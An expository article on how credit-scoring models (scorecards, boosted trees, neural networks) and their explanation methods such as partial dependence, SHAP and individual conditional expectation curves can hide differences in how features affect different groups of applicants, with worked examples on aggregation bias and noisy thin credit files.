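# Explaining how credit-scoring models treat different groups of customers

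## How credit-scoring models work and how they are explained

A credit-scoring model is a formula or program that uses an applicant's data to score how likely they are to repay a loan. Its inputs are called features. Examples are the number of accounts opened in the past year and the share of a credit limit in use, which lenders call utilisation. According to the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007), large American stores and finance companies began scoring applicants in the late 1950s, and most of the country's largest banks and card issuers were doing so by the end of the 1970s. Lenders use scores to approve or refuse applications and to set interest rates and credit limits.

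A model can use the same feature differently for different kinds of applicant. Four new accounts might lower the score of someone with a two-year credit record far more than that of someone with a twenty-year record. Some modellers want this. *SUBPLEX* (Chan, Yuan and colleagues, 2018) describes a year of work with credit modellers at a retail finance institution, and a visual tool designed for them that groups applicants by how a model arrives at their scores. The modellers wanted one model that could serve a very large number of customers and still discriminate well within different populations, so that it would not be "over-generalized with simple rules". An over-generalised rule fits the population as a whole but is wrong about how part of it repays. Suppose that opening several accounts in a short time signals trouble for most borrowers but is normal for recent immigrants, who have to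 build a credit record from nothing. If the model applies the same penalty for new accounts to everyone, the lender will refuse some immigrants who would have repaid.

This is a modeller's goal, and it concerns accuracy. Credit modellers use "discriminate" to mean distinguishing people who will repay from people who will default. A fairness reviewer may read the goal differently, particularly since Chan and colleagues' example of an ideal model uses different features for customers with different demographics. If "demographics" includes sex or race, the reviewer will ask whether the lender holds a legally protected group to a separate standard. Better accuracy does not settle that question, since US law bars lenders from using sex in a scoring system even if doing so would improve its predictions.

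### Scorecards and cut-offs

The traditional credit-scoring model is a scorecard, a table that gives points for each range of each feature. To build one, a modeller collects past accounts and labels them good or bad by how the borrower paid. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of the US bank regulator's examination manual whose text dates from March 2007, puts the usual minimum at 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants. The modeller then divides each feature into ranges and often gives each range a "weight of evidence", the natural logarithm of the ratio of its share of all good accounts to its share of all bad accounts. A range that holds 20% of the good accounts and 40% of the bad ones gets ln(0.5), or about −0.69.

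Next comes a logistic regression, which finds the weights that best predict repayment when all the features work together. With $p$ for the probability of repaying and $x_j$ for the value of feature $j$, the model is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b + \sum_j w_j x_j .$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of repaying. Points are the terms on the right, rescaled to whole numbers. Features carry overlapping information, so one that predicts well alone may add little to the others. The Federal Reserve reported that a typical model keeps only eight to fifteen features.

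Bücker, Szepannek and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring*, printed a complete scorecard. They built it from 10,459 records of people who had asked for a credit line secured on their home, which the scoring company FICO had released for a public competition. Every applicant starts at 385 points, and sixteen features add or subtract. Here are three of them:

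| Feature | Range | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation of revolving credit | up to 26.3% | +8 |
| | 26.3% to 59.4% | −3 |
| | above 59.4% | −13 |
| Age of oldest account | up to 87 months | −9 |
| | 87 to 134 months | −4 |
| | 134 to 266 months | +1 |
| | above 266 months | +5 |
| Accounts never in arrears | up to 58.4% | −24 |
| | 58.4% to 83.2% | −12 |
| | 83.2% to 95.4% | −4 |
| | above 95.4% | +5 |

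On this scale, a score of 500 means odds of 50 to 1 that the applicant will pay, and every 20 points double the odds. The starting score of 385 corresponds to odds of $50 \times 2^{-115/20}$, or about 0.93 to 1, which is a 52% chance of default. This matches the share of bad accounts in the data, a much riskier pool than most lenders face. An applicant who uses 70% of her revolving credit, opened her first account five years ago and has never paid late gets −13, −9 and +5 points for those three features. If her other thirteen features added up to zero, she would score 368, which implies a 66% chance of default.

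Banks turn a score into a decision by using a cut-off, which the FDIC defines as the lowest score at which the bank will lend. Management sets it by weighing the revenue from approving more people against the losses they would bring, and some banks send scores near the cut-off to a human reviewer. How much a single feature matters to an applicant depends on how far her score is from the cut-off. If the applicant above reduced her utilisation from 70% to 50%, she would gain ten points, which would change the decision only if her score had been no more than ten points below the cut-off.

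A scorecard is additive, so a feature value worth ten points for one applicant is worth ten points for any other, whatever else is in their files. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, point out that 85% credit utilisation carries the same weight of evidence in a fifteen-year file with no missed payments as in a two-year file with recent arrears.

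### What boosted trees and neural networks add

Logistic regression remains the standard in regulated retail lending, according to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026). The main alternative is the boosted-tree model, which goes back to *Greedy function approximation* (Friedman, 2001). A decision tree sorts borrowers by a short series of yes-or-no questions about their credit files, such as whether the oldest account is under five years old and whether there were more than three new accounts last year, and assigns a number to each possible path. Boosting adds up the outputs of many such trees. It starts from the same prediction for everybody and computes, for each past borrower, the gap between the actual outcome and the predicted probability. It then fits a small tree to those gaps, adds a fraction of that tree's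 output to the prediction, and repeats the process with the new gaps, often hundreds of times.

If every tree contained only one question, the sum would still be additive, because each tree would depend on one feature. Trees with two or more questions in a row can produce an interaction, where a feature's effect on the score depends on the value of another feature. For example, the trees might together deduct 15 points per new account from applicants with a short record and 5 points from applicants with a long one. An interaction can also reverse the direction of an effect. In a simulation by Sudjianto and Burakov, the age of a file counted for or against an applicant depending on utilisation. Estimates from boosted trees recovered this pattern, which ordinary population-wide weights often missed.

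A neural network captures interactions differently. It first computes intermediate quantities, each a weighted sum of the features passed through a curved function, and then combines them into a score. For example, one intermediate quantity might be large only when utilisation is high and the record is short. Chen, Ye and Ye (2022), in *Interpretable Selective Learning in Credit Risk*, treat logistic regression as the special case of a network with no intermediate layer. They found that logistic regression was good enough for most applicants, but that it notably underestimated the risk for a small share of them, on whom a network did better.

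That pattern resembles an over-generalised rule, but it is weaker evidence for interactions than it looks. The logistic regression in the comparison used a straight-line function of each raw feature, so it missed, among other effects, that a first late payment raises risk steeply while a sixth adds little. A scorecard with well-chosen ranges would catch this without any interaction. But a scorecard cannot let the late-payment penalty depend on the length of the record unless the modeller builds a combined feature by hand or fits separate scorecards to separate segments.

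How much the extra flexibility improves accuracy depends on the data. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen good account above a randomly chosen bad one. Kanziga and colleagues cite a 2015 benchmark of 41 methods in which models that combine many predictors gained three to five AUC points (hundredths) over logistic regression. Their own model, a logistic scorecard with a boosted-tree correction, gained 5.7 points over logistic regression on Taiwanese credit card data. It gained only 1.5 on East African survey data, where the outcome was having a bank account rather than repayment. On the home-credit data, Bücker and colleagues found that complex models barely improved on the scorecard, and the best performer was a logistic regression with smooth curves in place of ranges. So a lender who keeps a scorecard does not always lose much accuracy, and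 real repayment data do not always contain large interactions.

More flexible models are harder to interpret. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) notes that people cannot read a feature's effect directly from several hundred decision trees, because each tree may use several features at once. Lenders who use such models therefore need a separate method to explain them.

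### Global and local explanations

A global explanation summarises how a model uses its features across all applicants, while a local explanation accounts for one applicant's score. According to Chen and colleagues, regulators, managers and data scientists want global explanations to judge whether the model is adequate and fair, and a loan officer or refused borrower wants a local explanation of one application. A scorecard's table of points is a global explanation, and one applicant's points, compared with the average points for each feature, are a local one.

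For other models, a common global tool is the partial dependence curve. To draw it for new accounts, an analyst takes the records of all $n$ applicants, sets the number of new accounts to zero in every record, leaves everything else alone and averages the resulting scores. The analyst repeats this with one new account, then two, and plots the averages. In symbols, for feature $j$ at value $z$,

$$PD_j(z) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f\big(z,\, x^{(i)}_{-j}\big),$$

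where $f$ is the model and $x^{(i)}_{-j}$ stands for applicant $i$'s other features. If the model is additive, every applicant's own curve runs parallel to the average one, so the average describes them all. The method has a known weakness with correlated features, which the textbook chapter *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* describes: it averages over records that could not exist. In credit data it may pair an oldest account of two years with an average account age of ten.

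LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) explains a model's score for a single applicant. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, generate many altered copies of the applicant's record and run the model on each. They then fit a simple linear formula with only a few features to the resulting scores, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. Fidelity is how closely an explanation reproduces what the model does, and Ribeiro and colleagues warn that local fidelity does not imply global fidelity. A formula that matches the model well near one applicant may be badly wrong about another. The contributions LIME assigns to the features also do not have to add up to the applicant's score.

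Shapley values do add up. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players, and the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* gives the axioms that single out his formula. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought the idea to a wide range of prediction models under the name SHAP. The players are now the features, and the winnings are the difference between the applicant's score and an average score. The result for each feature is its attribution, the number of score points that the method assigns to it for that applicant:

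$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features and $S$ is any subset that leaves out feature $i$. The quantity $v(S)$ is the average score when the features in $S$ take the applicant's values and the remaining features vary as they do in a reference population, the group of applicants with whom this one is compared. The bracket is the change in the average score from adding feature $i$ to $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all possible feature orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$, so the formula averages the feature's contribution over all orderings.

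For example, a model with two features might calculate a score as $700 - 10a - 2u$, where $a$ is the number of accounts opened in the past year and $u$ is utilisation in percent. An applicant with $a = 5$ and $u = 60$ scores 530. The reference population averages $a = 2$ and $u = 30$, so its average score is 620. The attributions must account for the applicant's 90-point shortfall.

- Accounts first: changing $a$ from 2 to 5 takes the score from 620 to 590, a loss of 30. Changing $u$ then takes it to 530, a loss of 60.
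- Utilisation first: changing $u$ takes the score from 620 to 560, a loss of 60. Changing $a$ then takes it to 530, a loss of 30.

Each ordering has weight one half, so the attributions are −30 for new accounts and −60 for utilisation. The order made no difference because the score is additive. For an additive score, the attribution equals the feature's weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average, which for new accounts is $-10 \times (5-2) = -30$. Both calculations draw missing features from the whole reference population. Lundberg and Lee's full definition draws them only from people who resemble the applicant on the features already known, which can change the attributions when features are correlated. The attributions also depend on the choice of reference population. If the reference applicants averaged four new accounts, the same person's attribution for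 new accounts would be −10 with the same model.

Even a faithful explanation of a single decision does not give a general rule. In *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018) give the example of a model that rejects one person for having "too many accounts open" but approves another with just as many. They would prefer lenders to use a model that people can read in full, and the one they built for the FICO competition was as accurate as the standard machine-learning methods they tried.

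### Protected characteristics and proxies

A protected characteristic is a trait that the law prohibits or restricts as a basis for decisions. According to the Federal Reserve's 2007 account of the US rules, a credit-scoring system may not use race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex or marital status, and may use age only in restricted ways. American credit records do not contain a person's race or sex.

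A model can behave differently for different groups even when the characteristic that defines them is left out of its inputs, because other features, called proxies, carry information about it. Length of credit record is partly a proxy for age, since a twenty-two-year-old cannot have a twenty-year record. Several features may also form a proxy together when none of them does alone. Bücker and colleagues relay a warning from the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, that machine learning can produce combinations of borrower characteristics that merely stand in for race or gender.

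Suppose that 70% of one group and 20% of another have short credit records, and that group membership is not an input to the model. A scorecard that deducts 20 points for a short record will deduct an average of 14 points from the first group and 4 from the second. The groups' average scores differ, but every feature counts the same for everybody. The boosted-tree model from earlier deducts 15 points per new account when the record is short and 5 when it is long, so the average deduction per new account is 12 points in the first group and 7 in the second. In effect, the model uses the feature differently for the two groups, although two people with equally long records lose the same number of points per new account whichever group they belong to.

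In a national sample of 301,536 people, the Federal Reserve found that credit scores vary "substantially" among racial and ethnic groups, as the Daily Herald reported in *Credit scores not biased, but data types could be broadened*. It also found that the scores it studied predicted credit risk within every major demographic group. Neither finding shows whether a given feature acted as a proxy for group membership, because average scores can differ between groups due to such a proxy, actual differences in repayment, or both. To compare groups, the Federal Reserve had to match the credit files with data on race, ethnicity and sex from the Social Security Administration, so a lender with only the credit file could not have made the same comparison.

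## Why one explanation for everyone can hide differences between groups

Most global explanations are averages over all applicants. If a model treats two groups in opposite ways, the average mostly follows the larger group, and the explanation may be wrong for every member of the smaller one. Suppose 90% of a lender's applicants have an established credit file and 10% are new to credit. In both groups, a third of applicants opened no account in the past year, a third opened one and a third opened two. Each new account lowers the score by 10 points for applicants with established files and raises it by 10 points for those new to credit.

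| New accounts | Score, established file | Score, new to credit | Average, 90/10 mix | Average, 50/50 mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 640 | 620 | 638 | 630 |
| 1 | 630 | 630 | 630 | 630 |
| 2 | 620 | 640 | 622 | 630 |

The column for the 90/10 mix is the model's partial dependence curve. Its top entry, the average score with no new accounts, is 0.9 × 640 + 0.1 × 620 = 638. Each additional account changes the average by

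$$0.9 \times (-10) + 0.1 \times (+10) = -8 \text{ points.}$$

A reader of this curve would conclude that opening a new account lowers an applicant's score by 8 points. The drop is actually slightly larger for applicants with established files. For people new to credit, a new account raises the score, so someone in that group who avoided opening two accounts because of the explanation would score 20 points lower than if she had opened them.

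If $m$ is the share of applicants who are new to credit, the slope is $-10(1-m) + 10m = -10 + 20m$, so the curve flattens as $m$ rises to 0.5, where the slope is zero. A model that did not use new accounts would produce the same flat line, although this one changes every applicant's score by 10 points per account.

The average of −8 is still the right answer if a bank wants to know how one more account per applicant would change the average score of its whole pool. But it would be a mistake to assume that each applicant's score would change by that amount.

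### What an importance ranking leaves out

Analysts often summarise a model by ranking its features instead of plotting a curve. They score each feature by averaging the absolute values of its attributions across applicants. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* lists SHAP, the usual source of these attributions, among the most widely used methods for explaining black-box models globally. Positive and negative attributions can't cancel out in this average, so a ranking would show the importance of the feature that the flat curve missed.

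It would not pick up the difference between the groups. Applicants with established files have one new account on average, so having zero, one or two moves their scores by +10, 0 or −10 points relative to their group's average. The sizes are 10, 0 and 10, with a mean of 6.67. For people new to credit the movements are −10, 0 and +10, and the mean size is again 6.67. An auditor who ranked features separately for each group, looking for signs of different treatment, would find the same figure in both. (Shapley values that compare everyone with the whole population give other numbers, because they credit part of the effect to the type of file.)

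A feature ranking can be stable and still hide differences between groups. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) ranked the features of 100 credit-card default models by their summed absolute SHAP values. The amount of credit granted came first in 96 of the models and second in the other four. This is good evidence that the feature matters, but the ranking doesn't show whether being granted more credit raises or lowers the predicted risk, or for which customers.

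An average size also combines how many people an effect applies to with how strongly it affects them, as *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) points out. Suppose a court judgment lowers an applicant's score by 100 points and 2% of applicants have one. Measured from the population average, the attribution is −98 points for those 2% and +2 for everyone else, so its mean size is 0.02 × 98 + 0.98 × 2 = 3.92. Court judgments would rank below new accounts, which never move a score by more than 10 points from the group average. *Explainable AI for Trees* recommends plotting one dot per person instead of a bar. In its model of mortality risk, these plots had long tails because many medical measurements with low average importance mattered a great deal for a few people.

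### Direction, size and relevance

A global summary can lose the direction of an effect, its size, or the fact that a feature matters to a group at all. Here is an invented case of each, in points per unit of the feature:

| What the average loses | Feature | Established (90%) | New to credit (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Accounts opened in the past year | −10 | +10 | −8 |
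| Size | Late payments | −5 | −15 | −6 |
| Relevance | Rent paid on time | 0 | +20 | +2 |

Losing the direction of a feature's effect probably harms applicants most, because anyone who acts on the explanation will do the opposite of what helps. Sudjianto and Burakov illustrate this with simulated credit files. They measured how much information a feature adds about default, with positive values for higher risk. Among applicants using more than half of their revolving credit, the true value for file age averaged −0.45 for files under four years old and +0.25 for older files. The population-wide values were +0.08 and 0.00. Among all applicants for whom file age carried material information, the population-wide value had the right sign in only 28% of cases. Sudjianto and Burakov built the reversal into their data, so the 28% is not an estimate of how often population-wide values have the right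 sign in real lending. The values also describe default risk itself rather than how a model uses a feature, though averaging obscures the direction of both in the same way.

In the same simulation, the population-wide explanation also overstated the effect of low credit utilisation. For applicants using less than 20% of their credit, it gave a value of −1.71 whether their files were young or old. The true values averaged −0.49 for established files and −0.12 for young ones. Most of the overstatement would occur even without group differences, because low utilisation mainly indicates that a person is not under financial stress, and late payments and credit inquiries already provide much of that information. But even a corrected population-wide value could not show that the effect was about four times as large for established files as for young ones.

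In *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019) built a test case where the right answer was known. They generated data with two features, A and B. Only A predicted the outcome in one half of the data, and only B did in the other. They then trained a neural network, which was 99% accurate, and computed a local explanation for each of 2,000 test cases. The explanations fell into a group of 953, where the typical case gave A 93% of the weight, and a group of 1,047, where it gave B 95%. Averaging the two typical explanations, weighted by group size, gives A about 47% and B about 53%. That average describes a model that relies on both features about equally for everyone, but the typical case in each group depended almost entirely on one. Their method drops the signs of the attributions before grouping them, so it would not separate the two groups in the new-accounts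 example.

Real data contain similar contrasts. In *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations*, Chang, Fishman and Neel (2024) searched four datasets for subgroups in which a feature's average importance differs most from its overall average. In a model of school grades, the mean SHAP value of absences was −0.15 for all students but −2.1 for a subgroup of about 2% of them. Membership in this subgroup depended mainly on whether a student's parents lived together and whether the home was urban or rural.

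The gap between the subgroup's mean attribution for absences and the overall mean is weaker evidence of different treatment than it looks. Chang and colleagues average signed SHAP values, which measure departures from the population average, so an overall mean near zero is normal even for a feature that matters to everyone. The subgroup's mean would also be far from zero if its members were absent more often and the model penalised every absence equally. Chang and colleagues warn that a correlation between the feature and the traits that define the subgroup may produce part of the gap, and that analysts should not treat a gap as proof of bias.

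### Individual curves

One way to see what an average conceals is to plot the curves before averaging them. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, called these individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves. The curve for applicant $i$ and feature $j$ is

$$c_i(z) = f\big(z,\, x^{(i)}_{-j}\big),$$

the score that the model would give the applicant if feature $j$ had the value $z$ and everything else in her file stayed the same. The partial dependence curve is the mean of these curves. For 100 applicants in the new-accounts example, the plot would contain 90 lines that fall from 640 to 620 and ten that rise from 620 to 640.

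In a real model, the lines start at many different heights, which makes their slopes hard to compare. Goldstein and colleagues therefore also plot centred lines, subtracting from each line its value at a common starting point. If that point is zero accounts, all 100 lines start at 0. At two accounts, 90 lines are at −20 and ten are at +20, so the average is −16.

Goldstein and colleagues reproduced the flat average by fitting boosted trees to 1,000 simulated observations, in which one feature had a slope of −5 or +5 depending on the sign of another. The partial dependence curve suggested no relationship, but the individual curves split into a rising set and a falling set. They also analyzed a clinical trial in which 156 people with depression received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. The average predicted difference between the treatments was again about zero, but the predicted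 difference for individual patients ranged from −3 to +3 points on a symptom scale, nearly a fifth of the range observed in the trial. The model generally predicted better results with therapy for married patients and with the drug for unmarried ones.

The spread of the curves can also be reduced to a number. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) subtracts each curve's own mean, computes the variance across people at each value of the feature, averages those variances and takes the square root. For the new-accounts example with a 90/10 mix, the standard deviation across applicants is 6 points at zero accounts, 0 at one and 6 at two, which gives

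$$\sqrt{\frac{36 + 0 + 36}{3}} \approx 4.9 \text{ points.}$$

The result is 8.2 points when the groups are the same size, and zero for a feature without interactions. Some algorithms that divide a population by effect choose their splits to reduce this number. But because it is an average over people, it shrinks as the minority group gets smaller. If only 1% of applicants were new to credit, it would be 1.6 points, even though the model would treat each of them as differently from other applicants as before.

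Individual curves are also hard to interpret when there are thousands of applicants. *Beyond Additive Decompositions* (2026) calls the result a "spaghetti plot", in which a reader can see that effects vary but not what structure in the model causes the variation. Colouring the lines by a second feature helps if the analyst already suspects which feature is responsible. Goldstein and colleagues found the role of marriage this way. Chan and colleagues propose subgroups as a middle level, because a global view is too coarse and single cases are too detailed.

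Much of each curve also shows predictions for hypothetical people. In a model of wine quality, Goldstein and colleagues found that the predicted scores of many low-alcohol wines fell and then rose as pH increased, but the data contained no low-alcohol wines in the range where the scores rose. They recommend marking the person's actual value on each curve so that readers can see how far the curve extrapolates from it.

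A spread of curves shows how the model behaves, but the underlying relationship may still be additive. To test for this, Goldstein and colleagues create 19 artificial datasets that have no interaction with the feature in question, fit the same kind of model to each, and hide the real plot among the 19 others. A viewer has a one-in-twenty chance of picking it out by luck. The plot from the depression trial stood out clearly, but the one from the wine data stood out only modestly. The test can help a modeller decide whether to keep an interaction, but an interaction in the model affects a refused applicant whether or not it exists in the underlying relationship.

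### Rule lists and imitation models

Another kind of global explanation is a small model in its own right. An analyst trains a short list of if-then rules, or a shallow decision tree, to reproduce the complex model's decisions and then reads the rules as a description of it. The usual check is overall agreement, the share of applicants for whom the rules and the model reach the same decision. Because this too is an average, the rules could match the model for every established file and for only half of the people new to credit, and still score 95%:

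$$0.9 \times 100\% + 0.1 \times 50\% = 95\%.$$

If the rules agree with the model on a share $A$ of all applicants, and a group makes up a share $m$ of applicants, agreement within the group can be as low as $1 - (1-A)/m$, or zero where that is negative. At 95% overall agreement, the rules could be wrong about the model's decision for every member of a group that makes up 5% of applicants. Even 99% overall agreement guarantees only 50% agreement in a group that makes up 2%, and a coin toss between approval and refusal would also agree with the model half of the time. These are worst cases, and only measuring agreement in each group can show how close a given set of rules comes to them.

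In the new-accounts example, suppose the lender approves scores of 625 or more. The model then refuses established applicants with two new accounts and new-to-credit applicants with none. The rule "refuse anyone who opened two accounts" matches every decision for established applicants. Among new-to-credit applicants, it matches the model only for the third who opened exactly one account. It refuses those with two, whom the model approves, and approves those with none, whom the model refuses. The rule still agrees with the model on 93.3% of all applicants.

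Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to imitation models partly because a reader given explanations that are wrong 10% of the time cannot tell which ones are wrong. She also points out that two models can make nearly identical predictions from different features. Her example is a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the data, so an imitation model could use race instead, match the predictions fairly well and make the original appear to depend on race directly. In lending, an imitation model that included a protected characteristic could likewise make a credit-scoring model appear to treat groups differently when it does not.

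A rule can predict repayment well without having high fidelity to the model it is meant to explain. In *How Simple Can It Get?*, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) simplified single-equation classifiers step by step, for example turning a 42-feature equation for loan default into a rule with seven features. On four financial datasets, fidelity could fall faster than predictive performance, so some simple rules still classified well but did not closely match the original equation. A lender could therefore have a rule that predicts default about as well as its model but refuses different people.

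A related problem comes up when only part of a model is readable. Kanziga and colleagues combine a scorecard with a boosted-tree correction, and they class some applicants' scores as driven mainly by the correction. In the East African survey data, the share of such applicants was almost the same for men and women, but it differed by 18 percentage points between location groups and by 32 between education groups. If a lender explained only the scorecard, some groups would get a much less complete account than others.

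### When one explanation is enough

Additive models do not distort a feature's effect in these ways. Their score is $f(x) = b + \sum_j g_j(x_j)$, where $g_j$ gives the points for feature $j$. The partial dependence curve for that feature is $g_j$ plus a constant, and all the individual curves are parallel to it, so one global explanation of the rule is exact for every applicant in every group. Scorecards are additive, and so are the point systems in *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (2026), which come from boosted trees with one split each.

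Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, proved a matching result for attributions. If a model has no interactions between features, SHAP recovers each feature's own function exactly, even when the features depend strongly on one another, as long as it draws missing features from the whole reference population. If the model has interactions, each attribution includes a share of them, so two applicants with the same number of new accounts can receive different attributions for that number.

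A single explanation of a feature can be useful for every group if that feature does not interact with the others, even if the rest of the model is not additive. A lender with a flexible model may therefore need separate explanations for only a few features. The partial dependence curve cannot show which ones, because individual curves that cross can have the same average as curves that are parallel. The analyst needs the individual curves to identify these features.

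The curves must be plotted on the scale on which the model is additive, or they will show a difference between groups that isn't in the model's rule. On the scorecard described earlier, losing 20 points always halves the odds of repayment. This raises the chance of default from 2.0% to 3.8% for an applicant with odds of 50 to 1, and from 50% to 67% for one with even odds. The two applicants' curves are parallel when plotted in points but diverge when plotted as probabilities. If the riskier applicants are mostly new to credit, the probability plot will make the model appear to penalise customers who are new to credit more heavily.

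A model can be wrong about a group even when its explanation is exact. If groups in a population follow opposite patterns, an additive model fitted to all of them has to average those patterns, so the over-generalised rule is in the scores rather than in the explanation. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* illustrates this with bicycle rentals, which peak at the morning and evening commute on working days and around midday on days off. An additive model has only one curve for the hour of the day, so it blends the two patterns and predicts less accurately. Chang and colleagues retell the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork's example of a rule that misjudges people. Bright students in the majority go into finance, while bright students in a small minority are steered towards mathematics. A rule that selects finance students finds most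 of the bright students. A single explanation of that rule would be exact for every student, but the rule would still miss the minority's best mathematicians.

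## Why the same information predicts repayment differently across groups

Groups can differ in how their credit files relate to repayment before anyone builds a model. Write $y=1$ for a borrower who defaults, $x$ for the features and $g$ for the group. A single scoring rule can be right for everyone if

$$P(y=1 \mid x, g) = P(y=1 \mid x),$$

which means that two people with the same file are equally likely to default whichever group they belong to. The groups' average scores may still be far apart, because their files differ. If the equation fails, one group may simply default more often at every value of a feature. The feature then counts the same in both groups, and a shared rule is only set at the wrong level. Or the effect of the feature may differ, so that a new account predicts trouble in one group and nothing in the other. Gaps in average scores, approval rates or accuracy can appear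 in any of these cases, so they do not by themselves show that a feature acts differently.

### Aggregation bias

Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, use the term aggregation bias for the harm that arises when one model serves groups whose features relate to the outcome in different ways. In their example, levels of HbA1c, a blood measure that doctors use to diagnose and monitor diabetes, differ in complex ways across ethnicities and sexes. So a single model that predicts complications is unlikely to be the best one for any group, even if the training data represent all groups equally.

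In lending, the recent immigrants described earlier could be such a group. In this invented example, they make up 10% of borrowers. Among both recent immigrants and other borrowers, a third opened no account in the past year, a third opened one and a third opened two.

| New accounts | Default rate, other borrowers | Default rate, recent immigrants | Prediction of a single rule |
|---|---|---|---|
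| 0 | 2% | 5% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 8% | 5% | 7.7% |

New accounts don't help predict whether the immigrants will repay, so the single scoring rule over-generalises when it adds 2.7 percentage points to their predicted default rate for each new account. If the lender refuses anyone with a predicted default rate above 6%, it turns away every immigrant with two new accounts, although they repay as often as the immigrants it approves.

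A boosted-tree model could learn the exception if the file contained something that identifies recent immigrants, such as a short credit record for an older applicant. But training minimises the average error over all past borrowers, so each group's errors count in proportion to its size. In the example, learning the immigrants' separate pattern would reduce the average squared error by about 0.1%, because nearly all of the error comes from individual defaults being hard to predict. If immigrants were 1% of borrowers, the reduction would be about 0.01%. Modellers usually stop growing a tree when another split would bring too little improvement, because otherwise the tree starts to fit noise. As a result, the model can miss a small group's pattern even when the pattern is real.

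Small groups also supply fewer cases for a model to learn from. Suresh and Guttag use the term "representation bias" for training data that contain too few examples of some part of the population, and they point out that it can occur even in a representative sample. A group that makes up 5% of the population makes up 5% of such a sample, and the model will probably be less reliable for it. When representation bias combines with aggregation bias, the model fits the dominant population.

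More data would help with one of these problems but might do nothing for others. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses more women than men. She fixes it by collecting more pictures of women. Her colleague also collects more data on women, to fix a model that rates them as less suitable for jobs, but nothing changes because the model learns from human ratings that are a poor stand-in for actual qualifications. Leaving group membership out of a model does not fix aggregation bias either, since the model then has less information to tell the groups' patterns apart.

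### Thin files and noisy records

A feature can also predict less in one group because it measures that group less precisely. This can happen when many of the group's members have thin files, which are credit records too short or sparse to provide much information about the applicant. One late payment out of six might be bad luck, while ten out of sixty is the same share but better evidence of a habit.

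The effect of noise has a simple formula. Suppose each applicant has a true level of risk $\theta$, and the lender sees a signal $s = \theta + u$, where $u$ is noise. If risk and noise are both normally distributed, with variances $\sigma_\theta^2$ and $\sigma_u^2$, and average risk is $\mu$, the best estimate of an applicant's risk is

$$E[\theta \mid s] = \mu + \frac{\sigma_\theta^2}{\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_u^2}\,(s - \mu).$$

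The fraction is the weight the lender should give the signal. If the variance of true risk is 1 in both groups, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in one group and 1.1 in the other, the weights are 1/1.25 = 0.80 and 1/2.21 = 0.45. When an applicant's signal is two units worse than average, the lender should raise its estimate of her risk by 1.6 units if she belongs to the group with precise records, but by only 0.9 if she belongs to the group with noisy ones. A rule fitted mostly to the precise group will overestimate risk for people in the noisy group whose files look bad and underestimate it for those whose files look good.

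The noise in this example is 2.2 times as large in one group as in the other, the ratio that Blattner and Nelson (2021) estimated in *How Costly is Noise?* for the credit scores of minority and non-minority mortgage applicants in the United States. They linked the credit bureau TransUnion's files on 50 million anonymised consumers, covering 2009 to 2017, to property records, marketing data and lender information. They inferred minority status from names and addresses, and classed the quarter of applicants with the lowest estimated incomes as low-income.

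Blattner and Nelson first checked how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used commercial score, predicted serious arrears in the two years after a mortgage application. The AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for low-income applicants than for higher-income applicants. The share of variation in default that the score explained was 18% lower for minority applicants and 16% lower for low-income applicants. The line relating score to default was also flatter in both disadvantaged groups, as the formula predicts for a noisier signal.

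Much of the gap came from differences in applicants' credit files. The AUC was 0.72 for applicants with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with ten to fourteen, and minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two. The score also worked less well for people who had already defaulted, with an AUC of 0.82 for files with no past default and 0.72 for files with a severe one. Minority applicants were also about twice as likely as others to have a severe default on file.

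To measure the combined effect, Blattner and Nelson sorted applicants into nine types of file, by past defaults, thickness and whether the file included a mortgage. They then estimated how large the accuracy gap would be if the score worked equally well for both groups within each type. For minority applicants, the different mix of files alone would produce a gap of 0.025, or 46% of the actual gap of 0.054. Across their comparisons by minority status and by income, this share ranged from 46% to 53%. This part of the gap could arise even if every feature meant the same thing for both groups, for example if thin files were equally hard to score in both but one group had more of them.

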